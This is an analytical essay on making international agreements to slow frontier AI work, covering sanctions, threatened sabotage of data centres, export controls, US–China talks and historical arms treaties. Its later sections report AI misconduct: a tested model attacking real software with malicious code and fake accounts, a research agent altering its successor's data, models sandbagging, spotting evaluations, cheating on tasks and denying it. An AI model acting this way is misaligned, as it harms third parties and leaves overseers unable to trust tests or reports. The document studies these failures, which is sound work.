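Gan's game shows how much sanctions might help. Without them, monitoring must have a 32 per cent chance of catching a breakout in time. If sanctions reduce a caught cheat's payoff by another 1.0, a 22 per cent chance is enough. Two years into the pause, the countries would then need about 0.043 findings a month instead of 0.067. They are willing to pay for up to 0.056, so sanctions could sustain an agreement that would otherwise have failed by then.

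This calculation leaves out the harm that sanctions do to the countries that impose them. It also assumes that everyone expects sanctions, though allies may disagree about whether a breach was serious. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, think penalties would have to be very strong and might have to apply even to small breaches. They find few concrete proposals for such penalties beyond severe economic sanctions.

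Restricting chips has an advantage over ordinary trade sanctions because it also slows the breakout. A country that loses access to new chips has to work with those it already has. The effect would be weaker against a country that makes its own chips or has stockpiled them.

### Sabotage as a backstop

Sanctions are of little use against a country that has already gained a decisive advantage. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose stopping a country's AI project before it reaches that point. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), states would sabotage any rival's attempt to dominate the others through AI. They would start with covert interference and could escalate to open cyberattacks, then to physical strikes on data centres. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that such a regime may be the default.

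Hendrycks and Khoja argue that threats of sabotage support an agreement, because wary rivals are unlikely to accept a halt unless they can detect and stop violations. Governments will be tempted to attack a project that threatens their survival whether or not anyone has endorsed MAIM. Agreed warnings and known limits could make it less likely that such an attack starts by mistake.

Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, doubt that the threat of sabotage would deter a determined state. A state that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so it might as well try. This objection is weaker when the threat supports an agreement that also offers rewards, because a state that cheats would then lose its share of the benefits as well as its project. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) likewise recommends studying how to combine threats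 with credible promises to share benefits.

MIRI also doubts that sabotage would do more than delay a project. Developers can restore a damaged model from an earlier copy. Even the Stuxnet worm, which damaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only 11 per cent of those it could have reached. In tabletop exercises about AI competition, players representing the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects, and both projects continued at a slower pace.

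However, delaying a cheat might be enough to support an agreement. In Gan's example, the agreement ends eight months earlier if the leader needs two months to restart. If sabotage held up the cheat for those two months, the agreement could again last until month 18.9. Sabotage would only have to give the victim time to catch up, which is easier than destroying the rival's programme.

### Objections to threatening sabotage

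Attackers need to know what they are attacking, and AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) warns that a government might misread chips meant for a national cloud service as a bid for superintelligence, or miss a real breakthrough in algorithms. American officials said they were surprised when DeepSeek released a strong model in January 2025 that had needed much less infrastructure than its American competitors.

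Even good intelligence can produce many false alarms when breakouts are rare. Suppose that one in twenty suspicious data centres houses a breakout, and that analysts identify 90 per cent of the breakouts but also flag 10 per cent of the innocent sites. Only about 32 per cent of the flagged sites would then house a breakout, so a government that attacked all of them would be wrong about twice as often as right.

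Deciding when to attack is also hard. Hendrycks and Khoja would treat fully automated AI research as a line that rivals must not cross, and they expect such research to take months or years to produce superintelligence. MIRI replies that superintelligence could arrive faster, and that developers could approach the line in steps too small to justify an attack. MIRI would draw the line much earlier, at making advanced chips or gathering large amounts of computing power. An agreement that required countries to declare their data centres would make an early line easier to monitor.

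Hendrycks and Khoja point out that today's data centres are too large and give off too much heat to hide easily underground. But sabotage, like inspection, will become harder if frontier AI no longer needs such sites. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum therefore think deterrence could slow AI for a while but not stop it permanently. During a long pause, the threat of sabotage would weaken as the time available to respond shrank.

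Better security could also make the threat more dangerous, because a rival that could no longer use hackers or spies might have only missiles left. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe how a government could wrongly believe that its opponent is training a powerful system in a particular data centre, attack the site and risk a nuclear war. They note that a race without deterrence would also increase the risk of nuclear war, and they do not decide which risk is greater.

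Rendall and colleagues doubt that states would start a preventive war over AI, partly because states may be unable to eliminate a rival's programme and partly because their leaders may dismiss the danger. But leaders who dismiss the danger would also be harder to deter, because a leader who considers superintelligence a fantasy will not expect anyone to go to war over it.

Threats of sabotage can also make governments less open with inspectors. A government that fears an attack has reason to disperse its data centres, conceal its progress and refuse to say where its chips are. Hendrycks and Khoja would treat heavy protection of an AI project, combined with secrecy about it, as evidence of hostile intentions. Yet a responsible developer also needs strong security to keep others from stealing its models. An agreement could protect declared sites that admit inspectors and reserve sabotage for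 undeclared ones, so that countries would be safer revealing their data centres than hiding them.

The effect on alignment is uncertain. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum worry that governments would train AI to overpower their rivals, which could encourage it to seek power more generally. But deterrence could also give researchers more time to solve the alignment problem.

### The disagreement over export controls

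The United States restricts sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. Anthropic wants tighter controls, partly because it expects talks with China on AI safety to go best when the United States has a large lead. It also thinks a lead would give the United States leverage over China on AI governance. It cites a forecast that the Chinese company Huawei will produce 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027.

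A longer lead could make the leader more careful. If controls lowered an American programme head's estimate of q from 1 to 0.3, her threshold would fall from 0.60 to about 0.22, with the other values unchanged. The same controls might have the opposite effect in China if officials there saw them as part of a plan to dominate their country, because they would then mind losing more. If they were certain that the United States would otherwise go first, an increase in W from 0.5 to 0.8 would raise their threshold from 0.60 to 0.84.

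A follower far behind may have no powerful system to deploy recklessly, so this effect might not matter for some time. But China could refuse an agreement that made its disadvantage permanent, or work harder to make its own chips. Anthropic acknowledges the concern about Chinese chip-making but sees little evidence that China will catch up with American and allied technology.

Export controls give the United States leverage only if it is willing to relax them in return for something. Chung's *A Playbook for Winning the AI Race* opposes such trades, and criticises the Trump administration for suspending one set of restrictions for a year in exchange for a pause in China's controls on rare earths. Keeping the US controls whatever China did might preserve the US lead, but China would then gain no access to chips by complying with an AI agreement.

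Chung also suggests renting computing power to Chinese customers through American cloud services instead of selling them chips. He presents this as a way for American companies to compete, but it could also support an agreement. China would have access to more computing power while it complied and would lose it after a breach. That loss would punish the breach and slow a breakout. Beijing would probably hesitate to depend on computers that Washington could switch off. It might be more willing if the chips were in a third country that both governments trusted to decide whether a breach had occurred.

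## Who has to join, and why they might refuse

Inspections, rewards and penalties mainly affect the parties to an agreement. If the United States and China slowed down while a developer elsewhere kept going, that developer could win the race. An agreement needs enough members to make slowing down safe, and each possible member has its own reasons to stay out.

### How the race can pass to outsiders

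The programme head's q is the chance that at least one rival goes first, so it grows with the number of rivals. Suppose she thinks each rival has a 90 per cent chance of holding back. With one rival, q is 0.10 and her acceptance threshold is about 0.11, using the same values as before. With five rivals, q is 0.41 and her threshold is about 0.28.

An agreement needs to include only the rivals who could build a dangerous system before the restraint ends, so a long pause needs more members than a short one. A developer three years behind poses no threat to a one-year pause, but it could overtake the members during the five-year pause in Plan A.

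The agreement may also speed up AI development in countries that stay out. Researchers who can no longer work on frontier systems at home may move abroad, and investors may fund their work there. Climate economists call this leakage, as when a factory moves abroad to avoid a carbon tax and emits as much as before.

Members could protect themselves with a clause that lets them restart if an outsider comes close. But they would have no right to inspect the outsider, so they would have to guess at its progress, and a member that wanted to leave could exaggerate that progress.

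### What the leader and the follower would accept

If everyone stops where they are, the leader stays ahead. The follower may therefore refuse to stop until it has caught up, or ask for chips or access to technology in return. The leader has little reason to agree to either, unless it thinks the race is very dangerous.

Suppose each of the two sides values its own safe victory at 1 and its rival's at 0.5. The leader believes it has an 80 per cent chance of winning a race, and the race carries a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe. Racing is then worth 0.9 × (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5), or 0.81, to the leader. An agreement would cut the risk of catastrophe to 5 per cent, but its terms, such as how many chips each side may use, determine who is likely to come first once the restraint ends. The leader will sign only if the terms give it at least a 71 per cent chance of coming first.

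The follower makes the same calculation but may disagree about who would win the race. The last two columns of the table give the leader's chance of coming first under the agreement.

| Risk of catastrophe in a race | Follower's estimate of its own chance of winning | Lowest chance the leader will accept | Highest chance the follower will allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 71% | 86% |
| 10% | 50% | 71% | 58% |
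| 30% | 50% | 33% | 89% |

In the second row, no terms satisfy both sides, because each is too confident of winning. In the third, they disagree just as much about who is ahead, but both fear the race enough to accept a wide range of terms.

American and Chinese observers seem to disagree about how far behind China is. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says that China is probably many years behind in making its own AI chips. Wang (2026), in *What Exactly Did China and the US Discuss on AI?*, a commentary on the Chinese technology site Huxiu, argues that the gap between the two countries' best models has almost closed. He cites a Stanford report on a public leaderboard where people choose the better of two answers. The top American model there would beat the top Chinese one only about 55 per cent of the time. These votes are a poor measure of a model's ability to do AI research, and they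 leave out models that companies haven't released. But a Chinese official who relied on them would see little reason to accept permanent second place.

The American government has given two reasons for not slowing down. In September, Bessent said that the United States could not pause because China would not. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a report from the think tank Center for American Progress, points out that this objection might disappear if China agreed to cooperate. In November, Bessent said that the best defence against dangerous Chinese models was for American companies to keep their lead. A Chinese promise to pause would answer his first objection but not his second.

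China's state broadcaster, CCTV, set out the country's conditions in a post that the Center for American Progress discusses. CCTV asked the United States to distinguish security threats from technological competition, and to prove that any rules would apply equally to American companies. The think tank considers the second condition less demanding than it sounds, because American developers already face more restrictions in the United States than Chinese models do. It also suggests that the Chinese Communist Party probably fears a reckless American company more than its own developers, since an uncontrolled AI could cause chaos that threatened the party's rule. If so, China, as the follower in the race, has a reason to join that does not depend on trusting the United States.

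So far, the two governments have left the most obvious bargain, one involving US export controls on advanced chips, out of their negotiations. US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said the controls were not on the agenda for the September talks, according to Phoenix's *China–US Trade Talks Add AI* (2026). Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University, told the Chinese outlet that this was not the time to seek a comprehensive AI deal, and that he would rather discuss each issue separately and reciprocally. This approach makes small agreements easier, but it leaves the country that is behind with little to gain from a large one.

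### The US–China arrangement of September 2026

The two governments announced their arrangement at the end of President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements, which are almost identical. Each describes a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a communication channel for incidents. The American version uses "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI, and promises another exchange "by" November, where the Chinese version has "in" November.

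Xinhua, China's state news agency, reports the same two results in *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). China's commerce ministry said the first AI dialogue had already taken place during trade talks earlier that month, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The governments also planned a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to the Associated Press story *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (ABC News, 2026).

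The announcements included a channel and another round of talks, but neither government committed to slowing development. The Center for American Progress had hoped the governments would also define the kind of threat that would require them to slow down, set up a working group on pacing, and publish their research on alignment and control.

Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear which incidents would warrant using the U.S.-China channel or what each side would tell the other. In mid-November, EconoTimes reported in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) that the two governments still had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

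Both sides had fairly specific hopes for the November talks. Bessent expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Yuyuan Tantian, an account linked to CCTV, spoke to people involved in the Chinese negotiations. Its commentary, *What Will China and the US Discuss in November's AI Dialogue?*, lists three possible tasks for the talks: defining what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control, setting rules for reporting incidents, and giving more countries a voice. The reporting rules would cover deadlines, the information to share and the consequences of failing to report.

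Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Reuters via AsiaOne, 2026). The pledge is broader than one from November 2024, when Xi and President Biden affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

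Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) is vaguer about the AI part of the meeting. Xi called for better communication and coordination to guard against AI's security risks and keep it under human control. Xinhua did not report the military pledge. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the pledge would work.

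By these accounts, the November round produced a principle for military AI, though only the American side called it an agreement. Neither Reuters nor Xinhua reported any shared testing methods, definition of a serious incident or limit on development. The two presidents plan to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### What an incident channel can change

The channel is useful mainly after someone has deployed a dangerous system. If an American model escaped and began attacking Chinese hospitals, for example, a prompt warning could help Chinese engineers block it and keep their government from mistaking the attack for an act of war. The channel does not bring mutual restraint, because neither government has promised to wait, and one side could still advance while the other holds back.

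A channel that worked well could make the programme head more willing to take risks. Suppose that warnings would prevent a quarter of the catastrophes from either side's system. The risk from the rival's system then falls from 0.20 to 0.15, which makes waiting slightly more attractive, but her own system also becomes less likely to cause a catastrophe. If she is certain that the rival will go first, she would now deploy a system that would have had a 76 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe without the channel, up from her previous limit of 60 per cent. The channel still reduces the danger from any system she would have deployed without it.

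The incident that Wang thinks led to the channel shows another limit. He recounts a CNN story that in spring 2026 an American military analyst used an AI chatbot to study a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. The chatbot wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. Aircraft had taken off for a boarding operation when a senior analyst reread the report on the ship and realised it was baseless. Neither government has linked this incident to the channel, and Wang infers the link mostly from the timing.

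A channel for incidents would help in such a case only if someone suspected a mistake in time to call. The November pledge would not have been enough either, because humans were already making the decisions, and most of them believed the chatbot.

Governments also have reasons not to make or answer calls when something goes wrong. A country that reports an escaped model admits that its safeguards failed and may reveal how capable the model is. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

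Over time, what the two governments learn through the channel could matter more than any single warning. If shared reports of serious incidents convinced both that a race carried a 30 per cent risk instead of 10, they might be able to agree even while disputing who was ahead. But a report showing that the other side's models were unexpectedly powerful could also make a government hurry.

### States without frontier developers

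Most countries have no frontier developer, so they would give up little by supporting a pause, and a catastrophe would harm them as much as anyone. They may still refuse to join. An agreement that lets a few countries develop advanced AI and forbids the rest from doing so would resemble the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which many non-nuclear states consider unfair. A country could also profit from staying out by hosting data centres for developers who want to avoid the rules.

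Some of these countries matter much more to an agreement than others. The Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea have unusual leverage because their companies supply essential chips or chip-making equipment. A country with cheap electricity and weak inspections could become important as a place to hide AI development. Others matter mainly because their support makes the rules more legitimate and penalties easier to enforce.

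On 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*). A UN framework could give countries without frontier developers a say, but it would change the race only if the United States and China accepted its limits. Neither country joined the Paris Call earlier that month.

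China says the UN should be the main channel and that it is also willing to keep talking to the United States. Its foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said this in September, according to Sputnik's *Chinese Foreign Ministry on the China–US AI Dialogue* (2026). A reporter had asked him whether the new US–China mechanism followed the narrower American approach, which concentrates on safety and warnings between particular countries.

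China and the United States are both gathering partners. China has launched a World AI Cooperation Organization, which the Center for American Progress describes as China's answer to Pax Silica, an American initiative on AI supply chains. *Foreign Ministry on the China–US Leaders' Meeting* (Zeng, 2026) reports that when the United States signed a supply-chain agreement with nine countries in November, another Chinese spokeswoman, Mao Ning, objected to "closed and exclusive" groups. If countries divide into two camps with different standards, each camp could justify continuing its own AI development by pointing to the other's developers as careless outsiders.

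### Why companies cannot simply agree among themselves

Companies could move faster than governments, but an agreement between competitors to slow down may be illegal. The US Sherman Act forbids agreements that restrain trade, and courts usually condemn a pact between rivals to limit output without asking whether it did any good. In 1978, the US Supreme Court rejected the argument that engineers needed to ban competitive bidding to protect public safety, holding that companies could not defend such a ban by claiming that competition itself was dangerous.

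*Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (Associated Press) reports that chatbot subscribers sued the four companies on 18 September 2026, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting slower AI development. The plaintiffs would have to show that the companies actually agreed, since American courts do not treat similar statements or behaviour alone as enough. It is also generally legal to ask the government for a law that slows everyone down.

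Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver to let companies discuss safety. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that safety work did not have to wait for one. They could both be right. Sharing test methods carries much less legal risk for companies than agreeing when to train their next models, but only an agreement on training would lower q.

In November, the US Chamber of Commerce published antitrust experts' views in *AI & Antitrust*. Most of the experts opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. An exemption could let companies use safety as an excuse to protect their profits. But guidance would protect companies less than an exemption, because it shows what the government will tolerate but doesn't stop customers from suing.

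The president already has a more limited tool in the Defense Production Act, which lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements between companies for national defence. Companies that follow these agreements gain a defence against antitrust claims. A law that set the pace for every developer would avoid the antitrust problem more completely, because companies would be obeying the law instead of making a pact. Neither approach would settle how courts in Europe or China treated a global agreement among companies.

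Some companies would refuse even with legal protection. A company that is behind would object for the same reason as a follower state, because a common pace could preserve its competitors' lead. It might prefer a rule that applied only to models above a certain capability level, which would let it catch up first.

### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 shows how an agreement can draw in countries that would otherwise stay out. It limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were used in refrigerators and aerosols and were destroying the ozone layer. Chemical companies expected to find substitutes, and some could hope to profit from selling them. DuPont, the largest producer, promised in 1988 to stop making CFCs.

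Members also made it costly to stay outside. They agreed to stop importing CFCs from non-members, and later restricted CFC exports to those countries and trade with them in products that contained CFCs. As more countries joined, an outsider had fewer places to sell these goods. Developing countries had an extra ten years to comply, and in 1990 the members created a fund to help them pay for it. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, and by 2009 every member of the United Nations had ratified the protocol.

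AI agreements could copy the trade measures by denying chips and cloud computing to countries that refused to join. This could work well against a country that depends on members for its chips, but it would be much weaker against China, which is building its own supply. Nobody could easily impose it on the United States, whose companies design most of the chips.

The comparison with CFCs also fails because a country that gives up frontier AI cannot buy a full substitute. Existing systems can do some of the same work, but they cannot give a government the strategic lead it may want. Partial participation is also less useful for AI, because a single developer outside the agreement could cause the whole catastrophe, whereas countries responsible for 90 per cent of CFCs would prevent most of the damage if they stopped using them.

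Catching cheaters has also been less urgent under the Montreal Protocol than it would be under an AI agreement. In 2018, scientists used atmospheric measurements to report an unexpected rise in emissions of one banned CFC, and later research traced much of it to eastern China. Emissions fell after the discovery, and several years of illegal production only slightly delayed the ozone layer's recovery. Atmospheric measurements would not reveal a secret AI system, and it might harm people before several years had passed.

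### US–Soviet arms limits

In 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to freeze their numbers of long-range missile launchers for five years. No other country had to join, because none had an arsenal close to theirs. Each side could count the other's missile silos from satellites, and both promised not to interfere with those satellites.

The agreement also shows why a follower would want to catch up before it signs. The Soviet Union was far behind in 1961, but by 1972 it had more land-based missile launchers than the United States, so a freeze no longer made it the weaker party. If China reasoned the same way, it would be most willing to sign when the race was closest, which is also when the response window is short and each side is most tempted to cut back on safety.

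Both countries got around the limit by putting more warheads on each missile. Better algorithms would let AI developers get around a cap on chips in a similar way.

AI is harder to limit than missiles in several other ways. A thief can copy a trained model over the internet and create another competitor in hours. Private companies build most frontier AI and sell it to millions of customers, so they have a commercial reason to keep building it. The two superpowers had no such reason to keep building missile silos, and because they owned the missiles, they could order their own forces to comply. An AI developer that found a much more efficient way to train its systems might also overtake the leaders within a few months, which Britain, France and China could not have done with missiles.

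### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in the same year as the missile freeze, but it had no inspection system. A country that suspected another of cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then greatly expanded its secret weapons programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military site in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. A senior scientist defected to Britain ten years later and described the programme, and President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged it in 1992. Attempts to add inspections to the convention collapsed in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft.

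The secret Soviet biological weapons programme is a warning about AI agreements that rely on promises, including the pledge to keep humans in charge of military decisions. It also weakens the hope that whistleblowers would quickly expose a large secret programme. Some Soviet scientists reportedly believed that the United States also had a secret programme, although President Nixon had ended the American one in 1969. Without inspections, even a country that kept its word could not convince its rival that it was complying.

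Inspectors might find a secret AI programme more easily than a secret biological weapons programme, at least while frontier training needs large data centres. A biological weapons laboratory can look like a vaccine factory and uses much less electricity. But governments would be more tempted to cheat on an AI agreement. The United States gave up biological weapons partly because it saw little military use for them, and neither Washington nor Beijing thinks that about AI. The Soviet biological weapons programme also ran for about two decades without giving Moscow a decisive advantage, whereas a government that broke an AI agreement might gain one in only a few months.

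## What agreements do about misalignment nobody has detected

Even if every rival joined an agreement and kept it, some of the systems they deployed could still be misaligned without anyone knowing. The programme head had a warning from her testers, so an agreement that made waiting safe could change her decision. When misalignment is undetected, nobody has a warning to act on. Roughly speaking, agreements directly prevent only the cases where developers knowingly accept a risk, but they can also make people more or less likely to find misalignment.

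### A formula for the two routes

Let M be the chance that a new system is misaligned, d the chance that its developer detects this before deployment, and a the chance that the developer deploys it anyway. The chance of deploying a misaligned system is then:

M[(1 − d) + d·a]

The undetected route contributes M(1 − d), and the accepted-risk route contributes M·d·a. Nobody knows the real values, so the figures below are assumptions. M is 0.3 throughout.

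| Case | d | a | Undetected route | Accepted-risk route | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.150 | 0.090 | 0.240 |
| An agreement that only lowers a | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.150 | 0.015 | 0.165 |
| Better detection only | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.030 | 0.162 | 0.192 |
| Both | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.030 | 0.027 | 0.057 |

The agreement nearly eliminates the risk from developers knowingly deploying misaligned systems, but it does not reduce the 0.15 risk from misalignment nobody has detected. Even if it eliminated the first risk entirely, the total would still be at least 0.15.

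Better detection is also only partly effective by itself. It cuts the undetected route to a fifth of its former size, but the accepted-risk route nearly doubles because developers now know about more misaligned systems and still deploy 60 per cent of them.

The agreement alone lowers the total by 0.075, and better detection alone lowers it by 0.048. Together they lower it by 0.183, more than the sum of their separate effects, because a better test helps more when the developer will act on the result.

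Some cases are harder to assign to a route. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI could cause a catastrophe, points out that testers may get an accurate result but people may then misunderstand what it means. The formula should count this case as undetected, because reassurance about a rival would not change the decision of someone who sees no danger.

### What the extra time is for

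Carlsmith's 2025 essay comparing AI development to exploring a cave also helps explain how an agreement could affect M and d. He defines a developer's capability frontier as the most powerful systems it has built or deployed so far, and its safety range as the most powerful it could build and deploy safely. The aim is to keep the frontier inside the range. Safety progress extends the range, risk evaluation shows how close the frontier is to the edge of the range, and capability restraint keeps the developer from crossing that edge.

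In the formula, safety progress lowers M, risk evaluation raises d, and restraint lowers a. Carlsmith adds that every developer's performance on these depends partly on outside efforts. A developer can use alignment research that others publish and tests that others design. An agreement could therefore improve all three, if the parties use the time it gives them well.

Amodei says the question about slowing down was always "what would you do with the extra time?" He compares doing alignment research on 2023 models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can now study these problems directly.

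A recent incident suggests that researchers do have a backlog. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had attacked real people's software during a test. When the institute and Anthropic published their analyses of the model's alignment on 23 October, Anthropic had already released a newer version, Mythos 5.1. If releases had been slower, researchers could have applied what they learned from one model before the next came out.

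Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe an objection that supporters of racing could raise. Alignment researchers need powerful models to study, because results from weaker ones may not carry over. They may also need powerful models as research assistants. If slowing AI slows alignment research equally, developers will reach a dangerous level of capability knowing no more about alignment than they would have after a race.

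The objection is stronger against a long pause than a short one, because researchers have not finished studying existing models but might eventually run out of things to learn from them.

In Gan's simulations, a year of safety research at the ordinary level of effort makes every later system about 36 per cent as dangerous as it would otherwise have been. If a year's work reduced M in the same proportion, from 0.3 to about 0.11, the total under the agreement would fall from 0.165 to about 0.06. But Gan assumes that safety research is equally productive however capable the available models are, which is the point in dispute. Quadrupling the share of computing power devoted to safety makes learning only one and a half times as fast.

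Even a small improvement could justify a delay. In his 2026 essay, Carlsmith estimates that about 0.75 per cent of people die in each year of waiting for safe superintelligence, and that each year also carries about a 0.1 per cent risk of some other existential catastrophe. He concludes that another year is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from misalignment by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. If every misaligned system caused a catastrophe, raising d from 0.50 to 0.54 under the agreement would be enough to reach the top of that range.

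Carlsmith expects AI to do much of the alignment research, because human researchers are scarce and slow. An agreement would then have to leave enough computing power for this work and allow the use of fairly capable models. But these models could themselves be misaligned, like the research agent in the earlier example, which passed every test and then altered the data for its successor. Researchers who rely on a misaligned assistant may end up with worse tests than they had before.

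Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who lead MIRI, instead want to use the time an agreement provides to make people more intelligent and have them solve the alignment problem. Carlsmith expects biological methods of raising intelligence to take more than a decade, longer than he thinks an agreement is likely to last.

Time also helps in a simpler way, because a developer that no longer fears losing a race can test for two months instead of two weeks, and investigate a strange result instead of explaining it away. If longer testing and better research raise d from 0.5 to 0.7, with a still at 0.1, the total falls from 0.165 to 0.111. The improvement comes entirely from the undetected route, which falls from 0.150 to 0.090. The accepted-risk route rises slightly, from 0.015 to 0.021, because developers know about more misaligned systems and still deploy a tenth of them.

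### Learning from other people's incidents

Shared incident reports can raise d because a fault in one developer's system may also be present in another's. For example, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which the institute asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network and deliberately left the model's internet access on. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the task in ways that affected real people and organisations.

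In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to attack other people through software they used. According to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), it submitted malicious code to a real project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The attempt caused no real-world harm.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the test in a simulation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated too, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when researchers asked it directly, that attacking would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, though the problem was worst in Mythos 5.

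The institute published enough detail that testers anywhere can now look for the same pattern. A short alert through the US–China incident channel might help a government block an escaped model, but it would be less useful to testers, who need to know how the model behaved, what it had been asked to do and how to reproduce the result.

### Joint safety research between rivals

Rivals have sometimes shared safety technology while preparing to fight each other. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) describes how the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonations. Both countries benefited from fewer accidents, and the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing secrets about the weapons.

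AI safety research is harder to separate from the rest of the technology. Bucknall and colleagues identify four risks for a government that works with a rival:

- The research may make AI more capable everywhere.
- It may help the rival more than the government itself.
- It may expose sensitive information.
- It may give the rival a chance to do harm, such as by hiding a back door in shared infrastructure.

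They conclude that research on verification and shared protocols may be the most suitable for cooperation. Verification research mainly helps each side trust that the other is waiting, so it lowers a. Shared testing protocols could raise d. Research on how to train aligned systems would lower M the most, but it can carry the first risk. For example, one method of training models on people's judgments of their answers made the models more useful as well as safer.

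Sharing some testing methods could also help a rival build a weapon. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) treats some research on assessing dangerous capabilities as an area of mutual interest, but warns that methods for drawing out more dangerous capabilities could be risky to share.

Cooperation is easiest where the parties already trust each other. In May 2026 UK AISI announced closer work with its Australian counterpart on good practice in evaluation, and in June the British and German governments issued a joint statement on AI safety. Such partnerships could improve tests that everyone uses, but they do not include the Chinese developers whose systems most worry American officials. American and Chinese academics do work together. In 2017 China overtook Britain as the most common source of foreign co-authors for American researchers, including in AI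 safety.

The difficulty grows when a party wants permission to build its next system. Carlsmith points out that a good argument for the system's safety may reveal how the developer trains it. Within one country, a regulator can keep that information from competitors. An international body would need staff from rival states, and each government would expect its secrets to reach the others' programmes. The parties could avoid this by banning further development, but they would have no agreed way to find out when it was safe to continue.

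### Why a misaligned system can pass

More time and cooperation will raise d only if the tests can find misalignment at all. One way to check a test is to train some models to be misaligned and see how many the test catches. Pistillo and colleagues reported that standard evaluations were still failing this check in November 2026.

Tests are hard to design partly because models can often tell that they are being tested. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases.

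A model that suspects it is being tested might still behave exactly as it would in real use. In November, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) looked for evidence of this in Anthropic's own results. Anthropic had examined one model's internal workings during automated audits and found signs in 43 per cent of the transcripts that awareness of being tested had shaped a substantive choice. The figure for three earlier models was between 32 and 36 per cent. But cheema found almost no estimate of how much the model's behaviour had changed, or whether for better or worse. Without that, outsiders cannot use the figure to judge how far to trust the audits.

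This problem makes it hard to tell whether alignment is improving. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that models newer than Mythos 5 behaved better in the institute's follow-up tests, but that Anthropic and the institute disagreed about whether this was because the models were better trained or because they were more aware of being evaluated.

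With M at 0.3 and d at 0.5, 15 per cent of new systems fail their tests. If only 7.5 per cent fail the following year, training may have halved M, or models may have become better at recognising tests, halving d. The test results are the same in both cases, but under an agreement with a at 0.1, the chance of deploying a misaligned system is about 0.08 in the first and 0.23 in the second.

A system could sandbag, or deliberately fail, tests that measure what it can do rather than what it tends to do. Bengio and colleagues cite experiments in which models scored lower than usual after researchers told them that high scores would lead to restrictions. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that a system with a misaligned goal would probably have an incentive to sandbag. It recommends comparing several ways of drawing out a system's abilities and watching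 for scores that fall below the trend.

Testers cannot rely on asking the model either. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five frontier models the institute tested cheated on cybersecurity tasks, and that most denied it when asked.

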